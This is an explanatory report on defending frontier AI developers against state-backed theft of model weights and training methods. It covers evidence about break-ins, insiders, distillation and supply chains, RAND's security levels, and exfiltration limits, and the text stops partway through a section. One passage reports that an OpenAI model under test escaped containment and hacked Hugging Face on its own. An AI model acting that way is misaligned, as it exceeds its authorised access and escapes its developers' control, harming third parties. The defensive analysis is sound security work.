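# Protecting frontier AI developers from state-backed theft: counterintelligence, cyber defence and economic espionage law

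## What is being protected, and who does the protecting

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American ones. They spend heavily on computing power, data and research staff, and this spending mostly produces information, such as files, code, designs and know-how. A foreign government that copied this information could avoid part of the expense. It could also run a capable model for hacking or weapons work without the developer's safeguards. Protection against such theft comes from cyber defence, counterintelligence (finding, understanding and stopping the work of foreign intelligence services) and, after a theft, the law. Most of the public record is American and concerns China, although other countries also spy and some have their own developers to protect.

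### What a thief could take

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that stealing the file is attractive because it avoids the need for the training compute (processing power), data and methods required to reproduce the weights legitimately. A thief needs only enough compute to run the model, plus its architecture (the structure that exists before training begins), which the thief may be able to work out from the file. RAND's figures come from the GPT-4 generation and are now old, but they show the difference in scale. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

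A thief who has the weights can use the model unmonitored, train it further and remove its refusals. The thief lacks enough chips to serve millions of customers, though a hacking unit needs far fewer, and also lacks the staff who built the model and know its quirks. The thief will not receive the next version either, so the stolen file loses value as the developer releases newer models. Even so, the loss is permanent, because nobody can recall a file that has spread. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral.

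Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts this knowledge by the stage at which it applies. Some of it improves training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Some improves a model that has already finished its main training, usually at low cost, and some makes a finished model run faster or answer better in use. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Frontier developers were also increasing their training compute about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew more than tenfold annually.

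A thief who steals a method can use it in every model they train afterwards, while a stolen weights file gives them one finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained it before its inventors published it would have had nothing to run on the first day, but each of its later models would have been more usable. This assumes that the rival had the compute, data and engineers to train large models. A rival without them could still sell the method to someone who had them.

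There is some dispute about how much good methods can help a company that is short of chips. The RAND study cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of efficiency, not of theft. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the compute and budget. The budget comparison needs care, because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts have put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

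Weights and methods also leak in different ways. RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Sending two terabytes at a steady 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, which gives a defender a chance to notice. A training trick, however, may fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop on algorithmic insights thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A company can't simply keep such ideas secret from its staff, because the engineers who apply them have to know them.

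Chip designs are a different kind of target, and many are held by companies other than the AI developers. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the US House intelligence committee, David Feith called compute China's principal chokepoint. He said that the leading American AI chips are roughly five times more powerful than China's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei may produce only one or two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity that year as the United States. To close that gap, a thief with a chip blueprint would still need the machines that etch and package chips, and people who can run and service them. Feith therefore lists the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML among the likely targets, alongside American chip firms.

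Data-centre designs could help a rival build its own data centres, if it can get the chips and electricity, and could also help a saboteur. Feith described a routine fault on a Virginia transmission line in July 2026, after which about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand switched from the grid to backup generators and voltage swung across the eastern United States. This was an accident and caused no blackout, but someone planning an attack would want to know how the controls that switch data centres to backup power work.

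Training data is the least exclusive of these assets. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND noted, so a rival can often gather something similar. The parts worth stealing are the developer's own additions, which include filtered collections, answers it paid experts to write, and records of what worked. A thief would avoid that work but would still have to pay to train a model.

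Unreleased models are also weights, but their theft raises additional concerns. A published model has no secret file to guard, and when a model is on sale, outsiders can at least study what it can do and prepare for it. A foreign service that stole a model still in testing might gain an ability that nobody else had planned for. The model would also be unfinished and might have faults that its developer had not yet found.

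### Hackers, spies and ordinary thieves

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from any attacker, while counterintelligence starts with the adversary. Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on US intelligence, defines counterintelligence as information and activities to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against espionage" and other intelligence work, as quoted in DeVine's (2018) report for Congress, *The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)*. The NCSC coordinates American counterintelligence, and its *How We Work* page describes two missions. The defensive mission is to protect secrets by learning an adversary's intentions, targets and methods, and the offensive mission is to exploit, deceive or disrupt the adversary's activities.

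If a developer finds an intruder on a research server, its security team will want to remove the intruder and close the hole. A counterintelligence officer would also ask which service sent the intruder, what the intruder searched for, and whether anyone on the research team has recently received a flattering invitation to speak abroad, which security software would not detect. Cyber defence and counterintelligence both depend on threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking, how and with what tools. A company can do most of the defensive work itself, but deceiving or disrupting a foreign intelligence service is work for a government.

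Some evidence suggests that human weaknesses deserve as much attention as technical ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which algorithmic knowledge could leak, and asked twenty specialists which were feasible for attackers. The specialists rated human intelligence and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. These ratings are the judgements of a small panel, not a count of incidents, but they are plausible because a person can memorise a method and leave with it. Insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access takes, leaks or damages what they can reach, is thus a problem for both counterintelligence and cybersecurity.

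A theft is state-backed if a government directs it, pays for it or knowingly supports it. The thief need not be a professional spy. American officials use the term "non-traditional collectors" for people such as students or businesspeople who gather information for a foreign state, and NCSC's *Resources* for companies includes an April 2026 bulletin about them. Commercial theft is meant to benefit a rival firm or enrich the thief. An engineer who copies code to found a company in Shanghai may strengthen Chinese industry, but the theft is still commercial if no government asked for the code, paid for it or knew about it.

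Real cases can be hard to classify as state-backed or private. An engineer may steal technology first and apply for a government grant afterwards, and the officials who award the grant may not know where the technology came from. Under US law, a trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Stealing one becomes economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its instrumentality or its agent. Because this test concerns the thief's intent or knowledge, a conviction for economic espionage need not prove that a state was behind the theft.

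A defender may be unable to tell commercial theft from state-backed theft while it is happening, because the same copied folder could be going to a start-up or to a ministry. The difference matters more when a company decides how much to spend on security, because an intelligence officer working from abroad mostly does not have to fear a lawsuit, as a commercial thief does, and can keep trying for years.

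### Strategic technology in private hands

Feith told the committee that during the Cold War, much of America's most sensitive technology sat in government laboratories, military sites, classified programmes and a fairly contained defence industry. The government decided who could enter these places, investigated their backgrounds and could punish them for revealing secrets. Private companies now own a very large share of the most sensitive technology. Feith compared this situation with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs partly in the New Mexico desert. Employees of an AI developer, by contrast, travel, change jobs, publish research and work with contractors and cloud providers.

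The old arrangement also failed to keep its secrets. Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its fences, partly through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was authorised to work there. Even with the bomb's design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and train people before its first test in 1949. That took years, and a thief of algorithmic secrets would be in roughly the same position now.

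The owner of the secret now needs more contact with the outside world to survive. Frontier developers hire researchers from around the world, which US export law complicates by treating the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as sending it abroad, a "deemed export". They publish, which attracts researchers and customers, but a published method is no longer a trade secret. They also sell the public access to their models. RAND observed that a commercial model has to be available online around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold its weights. Public access also allows distillation, in which someone trains one model on the outputs of another, without needing to break in. The US government calls this "adversarial distillation" when the copier acts covertly and against the provider's rules.

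A company will pay to protect its revenue, but if a stolen model helped someone attack a power grid, most of the damage would fall on other people. RAND made this point in 2024 when it argued that a developer's security plans could not remain a purely internal matter. Feith, who wants a much larger government role, goes further and calls these private firms' capabilities strategic national assets. He adds that Washington has no systematic way to notice when a young company's technology becomes valuable enough to interest a foreign intelligence service, and tends to find out when the company wins a defence contract or suffers a breach.

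Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say whether all of this knowledge should stay secret. They distinguish techniques that improve medical reasoning from those that lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction, and write that the balance of benefit and harm is highly contested for methods that make AI better in general.

### Who does the protecting

Most of the daily work falls to the developers themselves, since they run the networks, hire the staff and decide who may open which file. No federal agency stands guard over a private AI company. Five have a part in helping one:

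- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), under the Justice Department, investigates spying and trade-secret theft, and drives much of the country's domestic counterintelligence work, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Defense One*.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it often knows things about foreign hackers that companies do not.
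- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure to defend their systems.
- The National Counterintelligence and Security Center coordinates counterintelligence and security across the government and, according to NCSC, warns companies and universities about foreign intelligence threats.
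- The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the administration's term for AI, describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing models and for research on securing them.

Together these bodies cover most of the ground on paper, but several were losing people or influence in 2026. Lucas (2026), in *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind*, reported for NPR that the FBI's turn towards violent crime and immigration had left other priorities understaffed. The counterintelligence centre is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) cited officials who described a plan to shrink or close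 it. The centre still exists and has a director, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, reported that its parent office announced a 30 percent staff cut in July. CISA had no visible place in the White House's new AI task force when Geller (2026) wrote about it in October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

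The Commerce centre is small. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

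The tasks follow a fairly natural order, whoever takes them on. A developer has to judge the threat before it can sensibly choose a level of protection. RAND's scale, from SL1 to SL5, ranks defences by the strength of attacker they should withstand, and a company may be unable to reach the higher levels without help from intelligence and cyber agencies. The next task is to guard against people with authorised access and customers who might copy a model through its public interface. If something is stolen anyway, prosecutors and sanctions officials take over. Britain, China and other states divide these tasks differently, but everywhere protection has drawbacks for open research and for competition between companies.

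## Judging the threat: what is known about attempts to steal from AI developers

A developer assessing its risk of theft has to rely on an incomplete record. Intelligence agencies keep much of what they know secret, because publishing it would show foreign services how they are being watched. Companies may have commercial reasons not to disclose a break-in, and some thefts go unnoticed. The public evidence consists of court verdicts, official warnings, corporate statements, press leaks and opinion, which vary in reliability.

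A court finding is usually the strongest evidence, since the accused had a chance to challenge it, but it covers only the acts charged and may arrive years later. An agency's statement may rest on intercepted messages or informants that outsiders can't check, and the agency may also want a new policy or a larger budget. A company knows its own network better than anyone else, but it chooses what to disclose. Press reports can reveal what a company kept quiet, but they often rely on sources readers can't identify. Expert opinion helps explain how a theft might work but is weak evidence that one took place. The parts of a claim should also be judged separately, because there may be good evidence that somebody entered a network, weak evidence about what they took, and none about whom they worked for.

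In early December 2026, the best public evidence on each route into an AI developer was roughly this:

| Route | Strongest kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Press report, partly confirmed by the company | A hacker took technical details from OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 |
| Recruited insiders | Court finding | A Google engineer stole AI trade secrets |
| Copying through public access | Agency statement and company disclosures | Covert users, mainly in China, collected model outputs on a large scale |
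| Suppliers and data-centre equipment | Mostly expert opinion | Some equipment and software could give an attacker a way in |
| Investment and research partnerships | Agency statement, relayed by the press | A China-linked institute funded British AI research and passed on the findings |

### Break-ins at AI companies

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. Two people familiar with the incident described it to the New York Times, and their account also appeared in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The two sources said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The hacker therefore took some algorithmic secrets, whose value outsiders cannot estimate, but no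 model weights.

OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023, but the public heard nothing until July 2024. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the executives did not go public or call law enforcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government. OpenAI told Jackson that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", which more or less confirms that a breach occurred. The belief that no state was involved is the executives' own, and they gave up one way of testing it by not calling the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, has said that OpenAI fired him after he raised security concerns with the board. OpenAI denies this and disputes his description of its security.

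There is better evidence of a foreign attempt in 2024, although it failed. OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group suspected of being based in China, had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed OpenAI staff asking for customer support. The attachments contained malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data, but Fortune (2024) reported that, according to OpenAI, its security controls stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate accounts. The disclosure is good evidence that somebody made an attempt, but weaker evidence of who did, since the group's Chinese base is only suspected and a group based in China need not work for the government. China's government has repeatedly denied accusations of hacking, as Fortune noted, but it would probably do so whether or not they were true. Its denials are therefore weak evidence, as are accusations made without published evidence.

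Skilled attackers also try to make their attacks hard to trace to them. Hackers linked to China now run large "covert networks" of other people's compromised routers and similar devices, according to *Executive Summary* (2026), a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They use these networks at every stage of an operation, from scouting a target to stealing its data. A victim's logs may then show only a connection from a home router, perhaps in the victim's own country. The warning concerns espionage in general, so it is evidence of what these hackers can do, not of an attack on any AI developer.

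A breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, shows how wrong an early guess about the attacker could be. Hugging Face disclosed the breach in the summer of 2026. OpenAI then announced that its own AI models had escaped containment and done the hacking (Palmer, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*). The model responsible was being tested at OpenAI and acted on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). An analyst who had attributed the breach to a foreign state would have had to remove it from their list of state-backed attacks.

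None of these incidents is known to have involved the theft of a frontier model. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No such theft by a state appears to have become public since. The leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND counted are consistent with this finding, because people who had received copies of the models passed them on and nobody had to break in.

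### Insiders and customers

For theft by insiders there is a court finding from the industry itself, the January 2026 conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding for stealing AI trade secrets, although the court later acquitted him of economic espionage. Official warnings about insiders draw mostly on other industries. In the April 2026 bulletin on non-traditional collectors, ODNI (2026), the office that oversees American intelligence, names China, Iran and Russia as countries that acquire technology through such people. It describes three criminal cases:

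- An engineer with US and Chinese citizenship pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets about missile detection and fighter aircraft. He had applied to Chinese talent programmes with proposals to develop military technology.
- Two Russians pleaded guilty in 2024 to exporting controlled aviation parts to Russia, after giving false destinations such as Turkey.
- A court found a professor from China's Harbin Engineering University guilty in 2020 of conspiring to steal maritime technology. He had set up an American business, won over insiders at a technology company and created a joint venture.

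The three cases are good evidence about methods, and the professor's shows how one operation can combine insiders with investment, but none of them concerns an AI developer. Under ODNI's definition, a non-traditional collector has no direct relationship with a foreign intelligence service, such as tasking, training or payment, and may not know that they are helping one. Some of the people the bulletin covers would therefore not be state-backed thieves in the sense used here, unless another part of the foreign government had knowingly supported them.

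Evidence about countries other than China is thin. ODNI writes that Iran may pressure or reward citizens abroad for reporting on research, and that Russia uses people from third countries because of sanctions. ODNI doesn't name North Korea, but American courts have convicted people who helped North Koreans get remote technology jobs under false identities. The scheme mainly earned wages for the regime. A worker hired that way could also copy files, so an AI developer has reason to check whom it is really employing.

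Recruitment can look like ordinary paid work. US guidance from August 2025, reported by Export Compliance Daily (2025), describes a consulting firm that offered semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for "unspecified clients". A later review found that the firm was a front for China's People's Liberation Army. This example comes from an agency statement and concerns chip specialists, but an AI researcher could easily receive a similar offer and might answer a few technical questions without thinking of it as espionage.

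Copying through public access has left a much fuller record, because a provider can count accounts and queries. Feith told Congress that the White House had said in April 2026 that foreign entities, principally in China, were running distillation campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. An official advisory followed in September. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and adds that OpenAI has also reported distillation from Russia. These numbers are strong evidence of large-scale copying but weaker evidence of government involvement, since the AI developers mostly accused other companies.

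### Suppliers, equipment and money

A thief may find it easier to enter through a supplier than through the developer's own network. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the American company Gladstone AI, contains the most detailed public discussion of this. One of its examples is the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server's main board that monitors temperature, voltage and memory errors. The chip runs even when the server is switched off, and it can read the firmware that links the board to the operating system. Anyone who controlled it would therefore have privileged access beneath the server's security software. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of these chips. Harris and Harris expect that China has already targeted ASPEED, but they cite no case in which it succeeded.

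Harris and Harris also worry about the third-party software that AI researchers use. A specialist with experience of state hacking operations told them that software libraries used by leading labs had been compromised several times, by foreign intelligence services or by accident. An accidental flaw can be dangerous without being evidence of espionage. They are also concerned about leakage from hardware, and watched a demonstration in which an attacker reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the machine running it alone. They consider it plausible that some states could extract weights directly by related methods, but they have redacted part of their reasoning. Reconstructing a small model's architecture is much easier than taking terabytes out of a working data centre.

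Much of the concern about Chinese-made equipment relates more to sabotage than to theft. Feith told Congress that the Chinese manufacturer Deye remotely disabled its power inverters abroad in 2024 during a commercial dispute. Control over an inverter might let an attacker cut a data centre's power, but it would be a poor way to copy model weights, because inverters do not handle them. Developers have to work out which components handle data and which only keep the building running, and they have little shared guidance for doing so. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy consulted 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* and found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres.

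Intrusions at cloud companies are better documented. Harris and Harris report that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to reach sensitive data on cloud servers. Bengio and colleagues also note an intrusion into Microsoft's email. Microsoft rents computing power to AI developers, so these cases show that a state can break into one of their suppliers, though not that anyone used the access to steal a model.

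The best-known recent example of the research route comes from Britain. In September 2026 the security service MI5 said that a China-linked institution had funded academic research on AI and cybersecurity there and quietly sent the findings to Chinese intelligence agencies, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers may have unknowingly helped. If the account is right, this was theft only in a loose sense, because the funder presumably received much of the work openly as a sponsor. The case also concerns universities, which hold fewer frontier secrets than AI developers do.

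The Korea Daily's article, a round-up of other outlets' reporting, shows why such sources need care. It puts the number of Chinese government-backed hackers at 50 times the whole American cybersecurity workforce, which would be tens of millions of people. The FBI has usually compared the number of hackers with its own cyber staff.

The public record on theft through investment consists largely of warnings. NCSC, the American centre, published security guidance for technology investors in October 2024 and a bulletin on protecting Western start-ups in September 2025. An investor who asks to see technical plans before putting in money could copy them, and a founder short of cash has a reason to share them. But warnings mainly reflect what an agency is worried about, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often investors have stolen anything.

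### The claim that every lab is already penetrated

Harris and Harris also make the most sweeping claim in the public debate, that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has secret access to them. They add that other powers have probably got in too. They base this on twelve months of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former state hackers. In November 2024 they also inspected a data centre with former special forces operators.

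A former OpenAI researcher described one flaw that could have given users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The researcher said that the security team and management knew about both for months without fixing them, but did not know whether they had since been fixed. A former senior intelligence official described non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached China and circulated among university students there. In interviews for an earlier report, lab insiders said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

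If the OpenAI researcher was right, a thief had an opportunity, but that doesn't show that anyone took it. Harris and Harris argue that if they had heard of the flaws, China probably had too, which is a reasonable worry but still a guess. The claim about Google research would be much stronger evidence if anyone could examine the cases. Most of the interviewees are unnamed, so a reader can't tell how many had first-hand knowledge and how many had heard the same rumour. People who are alarmed about security may also be readier to talk about it. The text is heavily redacted in places, which may be necessary but leaves readers unable to assess those parts of the argument.

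Harris and Harris's argument is weakest where it moves from penetration to its results. They advise readers to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret of every American lab and has passed them to Chinese AI companies. In a footnote they name several likely recipients but concede that they have "no specific information" about which companies received the secrets. This may be a sensible assumption for planning defences, because it errs on the side of caution, but there is very little public evidence to support it as a finding.

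The developers' published replies are not very informative. Asked about Gladstone's earlier findings, Google DeepMind told The Washington Times (2024) that it takes security seriously. The newspaper also reported that the company told House lawmakers in 2023 that concerns about China had led it to rethink how it publishes its work. Harris and Harris themselves say most labs had improved their security somewhat by 2025, but not enough to stop a capable state.

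Others have since repeated their claims without some of the qualifications. Citing the Gladstone report, Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that insiders believe nation-states regularly steal frontier weights. The report based this on interviews from between 2022 and early 2024, so the testimony and the report rely on the same interviews and are not separate evidence. Both texts also attribute the OpenAI phishing emails to "Diplomatic Specter", although OpenAI had named SweetSpecter, and neither passage mentions that OpenAI said it had blocked the emails.

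Something similar happened in an international database of AI incidents based on press coverage. OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an entry in that database, classed the story as an incident with "realized harms and ongoing security breaches". The OECD's note on TIME's article about the same report describes vulnerabilities that could plausibly lead to harm, which is closer to what the evidence supports. Anyone who relied on the first label when compiling statistics would count an allegation as a confirmed breach.

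### Two tempting inferences

No theft of a frontier model's weights by a state has been publicly confirmed. How strongly this suggests that none has happened depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent estimate that some state has stolen such a model. If nine in ten such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of a confirmed case should lower the estimate to about 9 percent. If only one in five would have, the estimate should fall only to about 44 percent. In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *d* is the chance that a theft would have become public, the new estimate is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

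Nobody knows *d*, but it is probably higher for weights than for algorithmic secrets, because a file that large is easier for a defender to spot. Even a developer that found the theft might tell only its own staff and board, as OpenAI did with the forum breach, or tell an agency that kept it secret. A foreign service could use the model secretly for years. For algorithmic secrets, which can leak in a conversation, *d* must be very low. The lack of public cases is therefore some evidence against the theft of weights, but almost none against the theft of algorithmic secrets.

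Evidence that China has the motive and ability to steal AI developers' secrets does not show that it has already done so. Former officials testified mainly about motive and capability to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, who said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had diverted resources from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the range of targets had widened, particularly to include private companies. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that many individual US states were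 poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying.

The article on the hearing describes no specific break-in at an AI lab. The witnesses' testimony is expert opinion about who would want to steal and how well the government is prepared. They have relevant experience, and their case for more counterintelligence does not depend on proof of a past theft.

Persistence strengthens the inference that a state with a motive to steal has succeeded. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an intelligence service that tries 50 times has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With a 10 percent chance each time, success is almost certain. Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who catches one will usually close that route. A determined state could well have succeeded, but the probability depends heavily on the number of attempts and the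 odds of each, which nobody outside the agencies and companies knows.

A state or company may also have easier ways to get what it wants, such as reading published research, hiring experienced people, downloading open models or distilling a commercial one. Harris and Harris themselves credit DeepSeek with three fairly simple techniques that raised its computing efficiency more than tenfold, and DeepSeek published them. Mahmood argues that Chinese models have trailed American ones so steadily, by about seven months, that independent innovation is an unlikely explanation and distillation is a natural one. But a company with fewer chips that studied its rivals' papers and products might also trail them steadily. The gap doesn't rule out Chinese theft either, because a thief who is short of chips can't make full use of a stolen method.

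How much evidence a developer needs depends on the decision it has to make. A credible chance of a serious attempt is enough to justify better security, and the phishing of OpenAI's staff, together with the record of state hacking elsewhere, establishes that chance. Accusing a particular government or suspecting a particular employee requires evidence about that government or person.

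## Choosing how much protection a developer needs

A developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. Keeping out a lone criminal costs little and barely affects daily work, but keeping out the best intelligence services takes years of construction and limits where staff may work and what they may carry into a room. A developer with too little protection may have a model stolen, while spending too much money and time on security may leave it behind rivals that used theirs for research.

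### RAND's five security levels

People discussing this choice mostly use the scale in RAND's 2024 report on model weights, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, mainly from AI companies, the security industry and government, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated with the experts' help which attackers could manage each one. The sizes in the table are rough upper limits, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same sizes for algorithmic secrets in 2026.

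| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Few people with access, approval by two people, tools that use the weights without exposing the file |
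| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Weights on separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | Fully isolated networks, purpose-built hardware, armed guards |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything from SL1 to SL3. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is 9 percent, four about 0.8 percent, and eight less than 0.01 percent. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch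 off several of them, and then extra layers help much less.

A company that moves from SL3 to SL4 is preparing for attacks by states. State hackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so at SL4 RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The security team grows from at least two dozen people to about 100, at least ten of whom should have real experience with state-level hacking. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each year carry out more than 100 operations of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. By its definition, an SL4 system can "likely" stop most of them. Even SL5, the highest level, does not guarantee protection, since RAND says only that such a system could "plausibly" be said to stop most top-priority operations.

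RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because the necessary hardware was missing. RAND wanted a sealed module that would hold the weights and run the model but could never output the weights, and it knew of no existing version. A company would also need suppliers that national security agencies had vetted, buildings as secure as those for the most sensitive American intelligence, and counterintelligence support for its staff. The company can't buy most of this on the open market, and the buildings alone take years.

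Part of that judgement has since changed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that developers could build now, with proven technology, to run finished models. These facilities use strict partitioning, mathematical proofs that key components work as intended, and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. The design protects finished models in use, but developers must also protect models during training and research, when staff need much freer access.

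The scale is least certain at the top. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on state attackers ranged from thinking SL3 would stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Few outsiders have seen such an operation. RAND also says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that has installed every SL4 measure therefore has good reason for confidence, but it has not shown that it can stop a state attacker.

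### How the main defences work

Each copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and guarding a server well helps little if a researcher leaves a second copy on a test machine. Companies therefore try to limit both the number of copies and the number of people with access to them. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 20 people to copy the weights and 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits the output. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

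Better tools can ease this trade-off. A researcher can send a task to a program that runs the model and returns the result, without opening the weights file. The program needs careful design, because a function that reveals one weight at a time will reveal all of them to someone who calls it often enough. Much popular software for debugging models or studying their inner workings is designed for full access to the weights, so researchers would have to change how they work.

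Two-person approval prevents anyone from altering the code that guards the weights without a colleague's consent. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls several employees' computers can't propose a change and approve it overnight. Two-person approval fails if the system has an emergency override that skips it, or if the two people are working together.

Confidential computing is designed to protect model weights while they are in use. A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an attacker who controls the machine might read them then. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that runs approved code and shuts out even the machine's administrator. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this as a next step, although the versions available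 for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware.

Two years later, confidential computing still needed work. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists to rank what the field most needed. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations. This conflict of interest is more reason to doubt the paper's enthusiasm for audits and security testing than its ranking of confidential computing.

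The strictest defence is a facility with no connection to outside networks. At SL5, RAND would let no more than 50 gigabytes leave an isolated network each month, on storage devices that hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Isolation makes theft much harder, but attackers have overcome it before. RAND cites reports that the Stuxnet computer worm got into Iranian nuclear facilities, where it caused damage, with the help of hacked suppliers and a mole. Isolation is also less suited to a commercial service than to training and research.

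### How much time a slow connection buys

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because the files are large. The time needed to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A one-terabyte file contains eight trillion bits, so it takes about 22 hours to leave at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. The theft is still possible at the slower speed, but the defender has about three months to notice it.

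How much those months help depends on how good the monitoring is. If a security team has a 3 percent chance each day of spotting the transfer, the chance that it never spots it is 0.97 raised to the number of days the transfer takes. The table applies this to the full file and to smaller things a thief might take.

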